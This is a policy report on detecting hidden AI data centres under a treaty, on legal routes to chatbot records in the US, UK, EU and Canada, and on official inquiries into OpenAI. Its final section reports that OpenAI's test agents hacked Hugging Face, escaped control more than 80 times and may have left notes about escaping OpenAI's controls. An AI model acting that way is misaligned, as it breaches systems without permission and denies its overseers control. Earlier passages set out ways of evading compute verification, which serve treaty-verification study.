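Infrared cameras measure heat, which helps show whether a finished building is in use. A data centre tends to stay at a steady temperature because its chips run day and night. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish heat sources 3.5 metres across, and DataCentreNews UK reports that a future fleet could photograph a site up to 20 times a day. Steelworks and cement kilns also run continuously, so a warm roof is a reason to check a building but does not prove that it contains AI chips.

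More efficient chips will make the 10 MW limit a bigger problem. A 10 MW site can run about 7,700 H100s, which would take about a year to perform 10^26 operations under the earlier assumptions about training runs. At Omaha's projected 2028 efficiency, the same site could match 23,000 H100s and finish in about four months.

### Electricity, suppliers and communications

A data centre uses nearly as much electricity at 3 a.m. as at noon, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Officials with access to a power company's records can search for this pattern across its whole network. They will also find cold stores, telephone exchanges, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which have the same pattern. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 MW.

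An operator can stay out of these records by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on US naval ships produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a government could probably power a large secret site without using the grid. Generators can also reveal a site, as xAI's turbines did, but an underground reactor would be harder to spot.

A data centre needs chillers, transformers and generators as well as chips, and usually a building permit. When Epoch AI can't find a data centre in published satellite images, it uses AI tools to search permits and other documents for an address. Officials can search such documents in bulk, but hospitals and factories order much of the same equipment. A search could also miss a site with 100 chips, which may order nothing more unusual than an air conditioner.

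Intercepting communications mostly helps to confirm an existing suspicion of hidden training. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, but that traffic stays inside the building. The outside connection carries only occasional downloads and backups, which look like any other company's, and a careful operator can disconnect the training network from the internet. Intelligence agencies are more likely to learn something from the messages of the people who plan, supply and staff the project, but they can read those messages closely only if they already suspect someone.

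### Vibration, noise and underwater sites

A data centre's fans and compressors make noise and shake the ground, and its computing equipment emits electromagnetic signals. Sensors can detect these even if the site is underground and hidden from satellites. Because the sensors must be placed nearby, investigators can use them to confirm that machinery is running at a suspected site, but not to search a whole country. The readings can't easily distinguish a data centre from a pumping station, and an operator can dampen the vibrations.

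Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, worked out what these methods could detect if a government put 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The cluster would give off up to 200 MW of heat, but even in a slow current of 0.17 metres a second, it would warm the surface by only about 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Its electrical transformers would hum at the same pitch as ships and wind farms, and a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect them, which would probably put it inside the country's territorial waters.

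Building and repairing the cluster would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables it would need. Large training runs also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating government would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. That seems right, but it is not very reassuring, because both are hard to identify from satellite images.

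### Witnesses

Whistleblowers can reveal a site that nobody was looking for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Small sites are therefore harder to discover this way too, because fewer people know about them. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting a secret site, the chance that at least one of them does is 87% with 200 people but only 18% with 20.

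Investigators usually need a list of people to interview. They can ask air-conditioning engineers, equipment sellers and former employees about the same building and look for contradictions. They can also check what the relatively few experts in training advanced models are working on, since it would be suspicious if a group of them disappeared from public view. Witnesses may lie or misunderstand what they saw. For example, a guarded room full of servers could belong to a bank or to a military project unrelated to AI.

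### Combining weak evidence

These methods work better together because a building that looks ordinary by one measure may look unusual by another. Suppose a region has 4,000 large industrial buildings, four of which hide data centres. Power records show a high, steady load in all four and in 5% of the others, or about 200 buildings. A building with this kind of load has only about a 2% chance of hiding a data centre, which is hardly enough to justify a search.

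Satellite images then show unusually heavy cooling equipment at all four hidden data centres and, again, at 5% of the other buildings. If the two signs are independent, only about 10 innocent buildings have both. That leaves roughly 14 buildings, including the four data centres and the furniture importer's warehouse, and inspectors can reasonably visit them all.

Koopmanschap and Barten are too optimistic in treating power use and appearance as independent. Nearly all the electricity a building uses turns into heat, so many innocent buildings with a high, steady load will also have heavy cooling. If half of the 200 do, the four data centres are among 104 buildings. Officials can shorten that list by removing businesses with an obvious reason for both signs, such as a frozen-food warehouse. The furniture importer's warehouse would stay on the list.

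### What an inspector can learn inside

Scher and colleagues point out that an inspector who enters a building can see immediately whether it is a data centre. The inspector can also count the chips, check their serial numbers and compare their expected electricity use with the meter reading. A reading well above the expected figure may mean that there are more chips elsewhere in the building, although a mix of old and new equipment makes that figure uncertain.

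It is much harder to tell whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one. Training involves heavy traffic between chips, while running a chatbot involves a steady flow of users' questions and the model's answers. Inspectors could look for these patterns in network traffic or power use, but Scher and Thiergart think a well-resourced government could probably disguise them.

Inspectors can test an operator's account of a training run by repeating part of it. The operator keeps a detailed log and saves copies of the model during training. Inspectors choose segments of the run at random, repeat each one from the saved copy at its start, and check that the result matches the next saved copy. If the operator has falsified 10% of the segments, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

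The log could still leave something out. A site running 5,000 H100s for 30 days uses 3.6 million chip-hours. If the verified log accounts for 80% of them, 720,000 remain unexplained, which is slightly more than a run of 10^24 operations takes. The site could therefore have broken the limit that Scher and colleagues propose in their treaty against superintelligence, even if every log entry is true.

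Much of the equipment for this kind of inspection does not exist yet. Repeating a rival's training requires computers that both sides trust not to leak the model. Baker and colleagues also list unsolved problems with devices for recording the traffic between chips and sensors for measuring their power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster, which would provide raw evidence of how its chips were used. The method works only on clusters that inspectors already know about.

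Some cruder options are available sooner. Inspectors can easily confirm that chips are unplugged. They could also limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can still run models for users but can't exchange data with the others fast enough to train a large model.

### Training across many small sites

A developer can split a training run among sites that are each too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and use about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, so satellites could easily miss it. At Omaha's projected 2028 efficiency, each site would use only about 2.2 MW.

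This slows the training, as splitting a run among cloud companies does. But Google has already trained versions of its Gemini model across several data centres, and researchers have found ways for sites to exchange updates less often. Even if dividing the work added 30% to the cost, a government determined to break a treaty could afford it.

Some of the sites might not need their own building. Lawfare reports that more than 90% of public data centres rent space to several companies. A secret project could rent racks in one of these, where its electricity use and cooling would blend in with other tenants'. An inspector who found the racks would see only a twentieth of the project and might find nothing illegal in it.

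More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If authorities had a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 sites, independently of the others, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. That site's payments and network connections might then lead them to the rest. If the chance per site were 1%, the chance of finding at least one would be only 18%. Dividing the run therefore protects the developer only if the small sites are much harder to find than one large one.

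Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should concentrate on tracking chips instead of hoping to find secret data centres. That is good advice for new chips, but searching may be the only option for chips that have already disappeared.

### Searching at home and checking a rival

A government searching its own territory can obtain power records and building permits, interview suppliers and send inspectors. When it checks a rival, it can use satellites without permission, but flying a plane over a suspected site requires access to the rival's airspace. Scher and colleagues rate each method for both purposes, assuming that the countries have signed a treaty and share some information:

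| Method | Own territory | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful for 10,000 H100s, somewhat useful for 1,000 | The same |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat useful for 10,000, not for 1,000 | Very useful for 10,000, not for 1,000 |
| Supply-chain records | Very useful for both sizes | Very useful for both sizes |
| Interviews and informants | Very useful for both sizes | Somewhat useful for both sizes |
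| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful for both sizes | Very useful for both sizes |
| Inspections | Very useful for both sizes | Very useful for both sizes |

The ratings for electricity are surprising, because a government can get records from its own power companies far more easily than from a rival's. Scher and colleagues argue that large transmission lines are visible from space and that countries would share electricity data fairly readily. Koopmanschap and Barten think this method is limited against an unwilling state because it needs power companies to cooperate. Their view is more plausible when no treaty is in force. Inspections also depend on a treaty, so without one a government would have to rely mainly on satellites, spies, intercepted messages and defectors.

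Public information about China's data centres is particularly scarce. Strider's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* describes a network of more than 250 AI data centres that China was building in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered only 75 sites across North America, Europe and Asia in August 2026. The two sources use different definitions, but the gap suggests that outside researchers have examined only a fraction of China's sites, though intelligence agencies presumably know more.

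### Which methods are ready

Researchers broadly agree that human sources and basic inspections could be ready soonest. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that governments could start using satellite searches, informants and interviews within a year, but that many technical methods needed years of research. They assumed political will similar to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and called their assumptions very optimistic.

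In 2025, Baker and colleagues treated satellite images as a supplement to six stronger methods, whereas in 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten made them the main way to find large sites. They differ partly because Baker and colleagues were looking for methods that would work against a government determined to cheat, while Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that if someone is, even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection.

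There is a similar disagreement about sites that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect existing methods to be enough to control these sites because, in the worst case, inspectors can have the power cut off. Baker and colleagues want to check what the chips are doing while they continue to run, which requires the unfinished technology. A government that is making money from its data centres is unlikely to accept shutting them down as the normal way to prove that it is following the rules.

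Scher and colleagues' 2025 timetable for registering AI chips looks too ambitious for hidden sites. It would require authorities to register every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day of a treaty, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and those above 16 within two years. These deadlines roughly match how long each cluster would take to perform 10^24 operations at full speed, so in theory authorities would reach each one before it could finish a banned run. Owners who declare their chips could meet the timetable, but a disguised site with 1,000 H100s has no distinctive appearance or power use, and authorities are unlikely to find it in ten days unless a sales record or a witness leads them there.

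## How investigators obtain chat records, and the legal limits

A sales record or a witness may give investigators a name, but they usually need a provider's records to find out what that person has been doing with AI. Suppose the worried brother of the man who asked about the water plant calls the police. The chatbot's provider never flagged the man, so it made no referral, and the police will have to request his chats. Under American law, police generally need stronger evidence to obtain more revealing records. Most of the rules are in the Stored Communications Act, which also limits what companies may disclose voluntarily.

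### The tools available to US investigators

| Tool | What it obtains | Proof needed | Who approves it | Does the user find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | Nothing yet, but the company must keep a copy | None | The investigating agency | Rarely |
| Subpoena | Name, email address, payment details, login times | Relevance to an investigation | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency | From the company, unless the law forbids it |
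| Court order | Other records about the account, but not the chats | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | A judge | From the company, unless the law forbids it |
| Warrant | Prompts, replies and uploaded files | Probable cause | A judge | From the company, unless the law forbids it |
| Emergency request | Whatever the company agrees to release | Danger of death or serious injury | The company | Sometimes, afterwards |
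| National Security Letter | Limited details of who the user is | An official's certification that the details are relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation | A senior FBI official | Rarely |
| Foreign-intelligence order | Chats and account records | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | A special court that sits in secret | Almost never, unless prosecutors use the material |

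The police could send a preservation request on the day the brother calls. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to keep the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks. Without a request, the company might delete the chats in the normal course of business. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022) that such requests did not unlawfully seize a user's data, because he could still use his accounts.

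A subpoena would confirm that the account belongs to the man, and a court order might show when he used it and from which devices. To read the chats, the police need a warrant, which requires a judge to find a "fair probability" that the account contains evidence of a crime. The brother's statement that the man has talked about poisoning the town and plans everything with ChatGPT would probably be enough, but a statement only that he has been acting strangely would not.

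The warrant must also say what the police may look for, which matters when one account holds years of personal conversations. Steptoe's *When a Responsive Text Does Not Make the Entire Thread Responsive* (2026) describes a fraud case against Daniel Chu, the former head of a car-loan company. Agents with a valid warrant kept whole threads of his text messages, including exchanges with close family, because a few messages in each were relevant. The judge excluded some of those threads from evidence. By the same reasoning, a conversation about chlorine would not entitle the police to keep the man's chats about his marriage.

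The text of the 1986 act lets the government obtain some stored messages without a warrant, using a subpoena or court order, if it notifies the user. But an appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and large technology companies have generally insisted on one since then.

Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that both prompts and replies count as the contents of communications under the act. OpenAI requires a warrant for them. xAI is vaguer, asking for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". EFF, a digital rights group, thinks Anthropic could also be more precise.

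The act doesn't require the police to tell a user about a warrant served on a company, so the user depends on the company for notice. OpenAI's policy is to notify users before it discloses anything, but a judge can temporarily forbid this. If one does, OpenAI notifies the user when the order expires.

In an emergency request, the police must explain why they have no time to get an order and how the data would help avert the danger. The company can refuse. Agencies made ten such requests to OpenAI in the second half of 2025, and it released data in response to one. It has not explained why it released no data for the other nine.

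Intelligence agencies can also collect the communications of foreigners abroad under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. They don't need a separate court order for each target, because a court approves the general procedures instead. US companies may publish only broad ranges for the number of national-security demands they receive, so OpenAI reports that it received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025.

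Police can also get chat records without going through the company, by searching a suspect's phone. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism suspect who reportedly gave officers his passcode and permission to search his phone. The officers found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens.

### How often governments ask

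OpenAI received 794 government requests in the first half of 2026, more than 11 times the 71 it received in the second half of 2024. These figures don't include national-security demands.

| Period | Account details and other non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 37 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
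| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

Most requests still seek only account details. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI released data in response to 65% of those requests and 83% of requests for content. The rate for content may be higher because a judge has normally checked the request before the company sees it. One request can cover several people, and the 62 successful content requests in that period produced data from 84 accounts.

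Anthropic gets far fewer requests. It received none in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 20 requests for account details, two for content, and seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts.

These numbers are small for services with so many users, but they could rise quickly. Google received its first warrant to identify phones near a crime scene in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Police forces copy methods that work, and they have only recently learned that OpenAI can supply useful evidence.

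### Known suspects and reverse warrants

Investigators use an ordinary warrant to get records about a suspect they have already identified. The FBI, for example, obtained a known suspect's prompts to xAI's Grok by naming the account it wanted. When investigators have a clue but no suspect, they use a reverse warrant to ask a company which users match the clue. Police have used these warrants to ask Google who was near a robbery (a geofence warrant) or who searched for a particular address (a keyword warrant). With a chatbot, they would ask who typed a given prompt.

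The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data was partly of this kind. According to Gizmodo, Forbes found it in October 2025 among court records unsealed in Maine. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites, whom investigators knew only by a username. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his exchanges with it. In one, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek.

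The warrant identified the account by that prompt, its approximate date and the text of ChatGPT's replies. It required OpenAI to provide the user's name, login details, IP addresses and session history for April 2025, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet. The government has since arrested a suspect, and Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) names the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*.

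Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly limited. Investigators already had good evidence against the person they were looking for. Although they used a reverse search, it was very unlikely that a second account had received the same long replies.

A broader request would be much more troubling. If someone tampered with a water plant's chlorine and the police had no suspect, they might ask OpenAI for everyone who had asked about chlorine at water plants in the previous month. People phrase the same question in many ways, so OpenAI would probably have to search by meaning rather than exact words. The results would include chemistry students, engineers, thriller writers and nervous residents. The culprit might not be on the list if he used an open-weight model.

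OpenAI's policy requires that a request "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which seems to rule out a search like this. But a company policy can't override a warrant, so to avoid complying, OpenAI would have to persuade a judge to cancel it. Google eventually took a different approach to geofence warrants, which had grown to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. In July 2025 it moved users' location histories onto their own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants for that data. If OpenAI did the same with chats, its reviewers would also lose the records they use to find dangerous users.

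As of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have issued a binding decision on reverse warrants for chatbots, according to the Congressional Research Service. Courts disagree about older kinds of reverse warrants. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that a geofence warrant was a "general warrant", an open-ended permission to search that the Constitution forbids. But Fallon, a lawyer writing about digital privacy, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches.

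### Privacy in records that a company holds

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. If what they do doesn't legally count as a search, the amendment doesn't apply, and the user has only the protection of ordinary laws such as the 1986 act, which Congress can weaken.

Under the Fourth Amendment, one way police can conduct a search is by intruding on a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no such expectation for his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank and accepted the risk that it would pass them on. Three years later, the Court applied the same reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, to the phone numbers a person dials. Taken literally, the doctrine would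 leave every ChatGPT conversation without Fourth Amendment protection, because the user shares the whole conversation with OpenAI.

The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The police had obtained a robbery suspect's location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search because they revealed far more about his life than a list of phone numbers would, and because he had not really chosen to share them. It is hard to live without a phone, and phones create these records automatically.

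The Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026 made it harder for lower courts to treat *Carpenter* as a special rule for long-term tracking. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, the police used a geofence warrant to ask Google which phones had been within 150 metres of it. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

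The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location service. The Court decided, by six votes to three, that the police had carried out a search. The majority held that the amount of data makes no difference, and wrote that people don't give up their rights "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It also refused to decide privacy app by app, because nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves handing private material to some company.

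*Chatrie* concerned location data, so it doesn't settle the legal status of chats. But the majority compared a user's location history to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. Chats resemble emails at least as closely as location history does, and they can reveal more.

The best argument against protecting chats is that an email company only carries a letter to someone else, whereas a ChatGPT user is writing to the company's own software. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, complained that the majority never properly explained why location data isn't "truly shared" when bank records are. A lower court could use that gap to deny chats protection, but it would have to explain why asking ChatGPT about a lump shares the question in a way that storing the same note in Google's cloud does not. Most courts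 will probably protect chats. Names and payment details are closer to the records in *Miller*, and the police can probably still get those with a subpoena.

*Chatrie* also left open whether reverse warrants are valid. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether each stage of the warrant was specific enough and had probable cause. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have held that at least the second and third stages failed, because officers chose whom to examine more closely without returning to a judge. The officers originally wanted fuller data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Other companies may not insist, which is a good reason to require a judge's approval at every stage of a reverse prompt warrant.

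### When a company acts for the state

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those who act for it, so when OpenAI's reviewers read a user's chats for the company's own reasons, they are not conducting a search under the amendment. Under the private-search doctrine, the police may then look without a warrant at what the reviewers saw, but they can't use the company's report as permission to look further.

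In cases about child abuse images, courts decided how this applies to automatic scanning. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email with a known illegal file. Without anyone at AOL opening the email, the company sent it to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four images. The appeals court ruled that NCMEC was part of the government or acting as its agent, and that it had searched more than AOL had.

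In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images, and Google reported them before any employee had looked at the files. A police officer opened them without a warrant, and another appeals court held that he needed one. Some appeals courts disagree and treat the match itself as enough, because two files with the same code are almost certainly identical. A classifier that rates a chat as probably violent is far less reliable than such a match, so police would be unwise to read a flagged chat without a warrant if no employee had read it.

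In both cases, the courts treated the companies' own scanning as private action. That could change if the state ordered the scanning. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs after serious accidents. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a railway acts for the government when it tests its staff because the law compels it to.

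If Congress ordered every chatbot company to scan for planned violence, OpenAI would be scanning on the government's behalf, by the reasoning in *Skinner*. If people also have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chats, which *Chatrie* makes more likely, each scan would be a government search of someone whom no judge had found reason to suspect. A court could then exclude the chats, and often the evidence they led to, which might make it impossible to convict a man whose chats showed he was planning to poison a water plant.

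The Court still upheld the railway tests, because their purpose was safety rather than prosecution, and supporters of such a law could rely on that ruling. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court rejected a public hospital's programme of testing pregnant patients for cocaine and giving the results to the police. The hospital wanted to get the women into treatment, but its immediate method was to threaten them with arrest. A law that scans chats to send reports to the police looks more like the hospital's programme than the railway tests.

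A duty to report what a company already knows avoids most of this risk, because the duty applies only after the company has searched for its own reasons. Congress wrote the child-protection law that way, and the court in *Rosenow* accepted that a duty to report does not by itself make a company a government agent.

The distinction has weak points. A reporting law that also set a minimum standard of review would be partly a duty to scan. And since *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* treat a demand for private records as a search, a user might argue that the government needs a warrant to force a company to hand over his chats, regardless of how the company came to read them. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring companies to report only the user's identity and the reason for concern. The police would then get a warrant for the conversation, unless the danger was immediate.

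### The United Kingdom, the European Union and Canada

British law has no equivalent of the rule that a company forced to scan becomes the state's agent. The Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service covered by the Act to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. A court would ask whether the order was necessary and proportionate under human rights law. British judges can also admit improperly obtained evidence unless it would make the trial unfair, so a duty to scan is less likely to ruin a prosecution. To read stored messages, the police can ask a judge for a production order. A minister must sign some warrants, and a judicial commissioner must approve them.

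The EU's Digital Services Act more directly forbids governments from imposing a general monitoring obligation on the services it covers, though its duty to report threats to life still applies.

For users in most of Europe, OpenAI's Irish company requires an order under Irish law, so police outside Ireland must normally go through diplomatic or similar channels. New EU rules that took effect in August 2026 let authorities in most member states send orders directly to a company in another member state, which must comply within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge must approve orders for content, but a prosecutor can approve orders for account details. It is not yet clear whether the rules cover chatbots.

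Canada never adopted the American third-party doctrine. Its Supreme Court decided in *R. v. Spencer* (2014) that police need legal authority to get the name linked to an internet connection from a provider, and in *R. v. Bykovets* (2024) that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy even in an IP address. A request that takes only a subpoena in the United States may therefore need a judge's approval in Canada.

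In its statement on *Bill C-34* (2026), the Department of Justice Canada writes that a law authorising a search must balance privacy against the state's aim and intrude no more than reasonably necessary. Whether Canada could require companies to scan chats would depend on that balance. Canadian courts exclude evidence from an unconstitutional search only if admitting it would bring the justice system into disrepute.

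### A legal privilege for AI conversations

A legal privilege would keep a chat out of court even if the police had a warrant to read it. US law gives this protection to confidential conversations with lawyers and psychotherapists. VentureBeat reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for an "AI privilege". A court in a copyright lawsuit had just ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. The order covered free and most paid accounts, but not those of large businesses and universities.

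Courts have not created a legal privilege for conversations with AI. In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman who knew he was under investigation for fraud used Claude to write about 31 documents on his possible defences, then gave them to his lawyers. Federal agents found the documents on his devices. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could use them, according to National Law Review's *The Intersection of AI and Attorney-Client Privilege*. His reasons were that Claude is not a lawyer, the man's lawyers had not asked him to use it, and the provider's privacy policy allowed the provider to share users' data, including with the authorities. Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds AI Communications Are Not Protected By Privilege* suggests that a court might rule differently on confidentiality if the tool were a professional legal one whose contract keeps conversations private.

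A judge in a business dispute gave chat records more protection. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* describes a lending company's demand that OpenAI hand over a former president's prompts, uploads and replies. The judge blocked it under the work-product rule, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. The company plans to appeal. Even if the ruling stands, it would not protect someone who discusses depression with a chatbot, because that conversation has no connection with a lawsuit.

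The argument for a new privilege is that people now ask chatbots what they would once have asked a lawyer, doctor or therapist. Someone who relies on a free chatbot for legal help creates evidence for the prosecution, even if he has the same need and says the same things as someone who can afford to talk to a lawyer in private.

One argument against extending privilege to AI chats is that a professional's privilege comes with duties. A therapist can lose their licence and may have to warn a potential victim. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* reports that Diab, who opposes mandatory reporting, thinks courts could treat some chats like conversations between accomplices, which generally aren't privileged. That comparison fits the hackers who used Claude to break into companies better than it fits a person asking about depression.

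When the U.S. Supreme Court recognised the psychotherapist privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), it reasoned that courts would lose little evidence, because without the privilege patients would not say incriminating things to their therapists. This reasoning is harder to apply to chatbots. Millions of people already confide in them without any privilege, so a new one would remove evidence that currently exists. The Court's reasoning will apply better if publicity about police access makes people more guarded with chatbots.

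OpenAI also has its own interest in a broad privilege, which might help it resist demands for chats in lawsuits over its conduct, such as British Columbia's. Any privilege should therefore belong to the user, not the company.

A narrow privilege seems reasonable for conversations in which someone seeks legal, medical or psychological help, with exceptions for planning a crime and for serious threats to other people. Without those exceptions, a court might have to exclude the best evidence of an attack. Sorting the chats would be difficult, because one conversation can move from a legal question to a recipe to a threat, and someone would have to read all of it to decide which parts the police could see. A judge could give that job to a team with no role in the investigation, as courts sometimes do when agents seize a lawyer's files.

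## Investigating and sanctioning AI companies

When investigators suspect an AI company of wrongdoing, they want its test logs, its security alerts and the messages in which employees decided to continue. OpenAI has faced at least six official inquiries since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of these inquiries rely on laws written long before AI agents existed.

### The inquiries into OpenAI

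The attorneys general of fifteen states were the first to act, writing to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early August. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to keep every relevant record, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop this kind of testing until it could show the tests were safe. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the records include any notes an agent left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls. City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

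The letter was a warning, and OpenAI could lawfully have continued testing. Deleting records would have been much riskier. A company that can expect a lawsuit has to keep the evidence, and if it destroys evidence to hide it, a judge can tell the jury to assume that the missing material was damaging. After this letter, OpenAI can hardly argue that it didn't expect a lawsuit.

Alabama, one of the 15, went further and issued a subpoena in late August. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, is examining whether a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" broke the state's consumer-protection law, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. That law doesn't fit the case well, because OpenAI wasn't selling anything when it ran the test. Marshall would probably have to show that OpenAI misled its Alabama customers about how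 careful it was.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and announced a subpoena on 1 October. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. It did admit to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

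Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, though he could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas instead. The lawsuit also lets him keep investigating, because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This should help establish what the 80 cases were. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases OpenAI reported, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

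California and Delaware have extra leverage over OpenAI because both states approved its restructuring in 2025. California's approval came with a binding agreement under which an internal committee reviews the safety of each model, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026), which summarises a Politico report. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware has since issued its own subpoena. A state that can show OpenAI broke a binding agreement has a simpler case than one that must argue that a cyberattack is a consumer problem.

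Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions and a demand for internal records on 9 September, with a deadline of 1 October. He also accused the company of redacting important details, according to Reuters, which reported on the letter. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered in full. Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, so Hawley will presumably lose the chair in January. Democrats may well continue to press OpenAI on these questions, since Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had also sent a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman.

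The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers the whole industry. The FTC opened it in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and confirmed it on 30 September. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* says the agency plans to demand information and compel testimony from executives at several organisations. One of these is METR, the research group that helped investigate the July breach, which is presumably included as a witness.

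| Inquiry | Legal basis | What the authority can do if OpenAI refuses | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 states | State consumer-protection and privacy laws | Issue subpoenas or sue | No joint lawsuit |
| Alabama | State consumer-protection law | Ask a court to enforce the subpoena, then seek penalties for contempt | None announced |
| California | Mainly its law on unfair business practices | The same, or sue | Lawsuit filed, no ruling |
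| Senate subcommittee | Congress's power to gather facts for legislation | Issue a subpoena, then ask a court to enforce it or refer the matter for prosecution | No findings published |
| FTC | Federal law on unfair or deceptive practices | Ask a federal court to enforce its demands | No violation announced |

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It has to obtain an order first and can then seek fines if the company violates the order. The most likely outcome for an AI company is therefore a settlement with rules it must follow for years.

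### Powers designed for AI

The EU AI Act gives the AI Office its own powers to investigate, so it doesn't have to rely on consumer law. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents from a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. If the documents are insufficient, or it suspects a risk on a European scale, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and demand access to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

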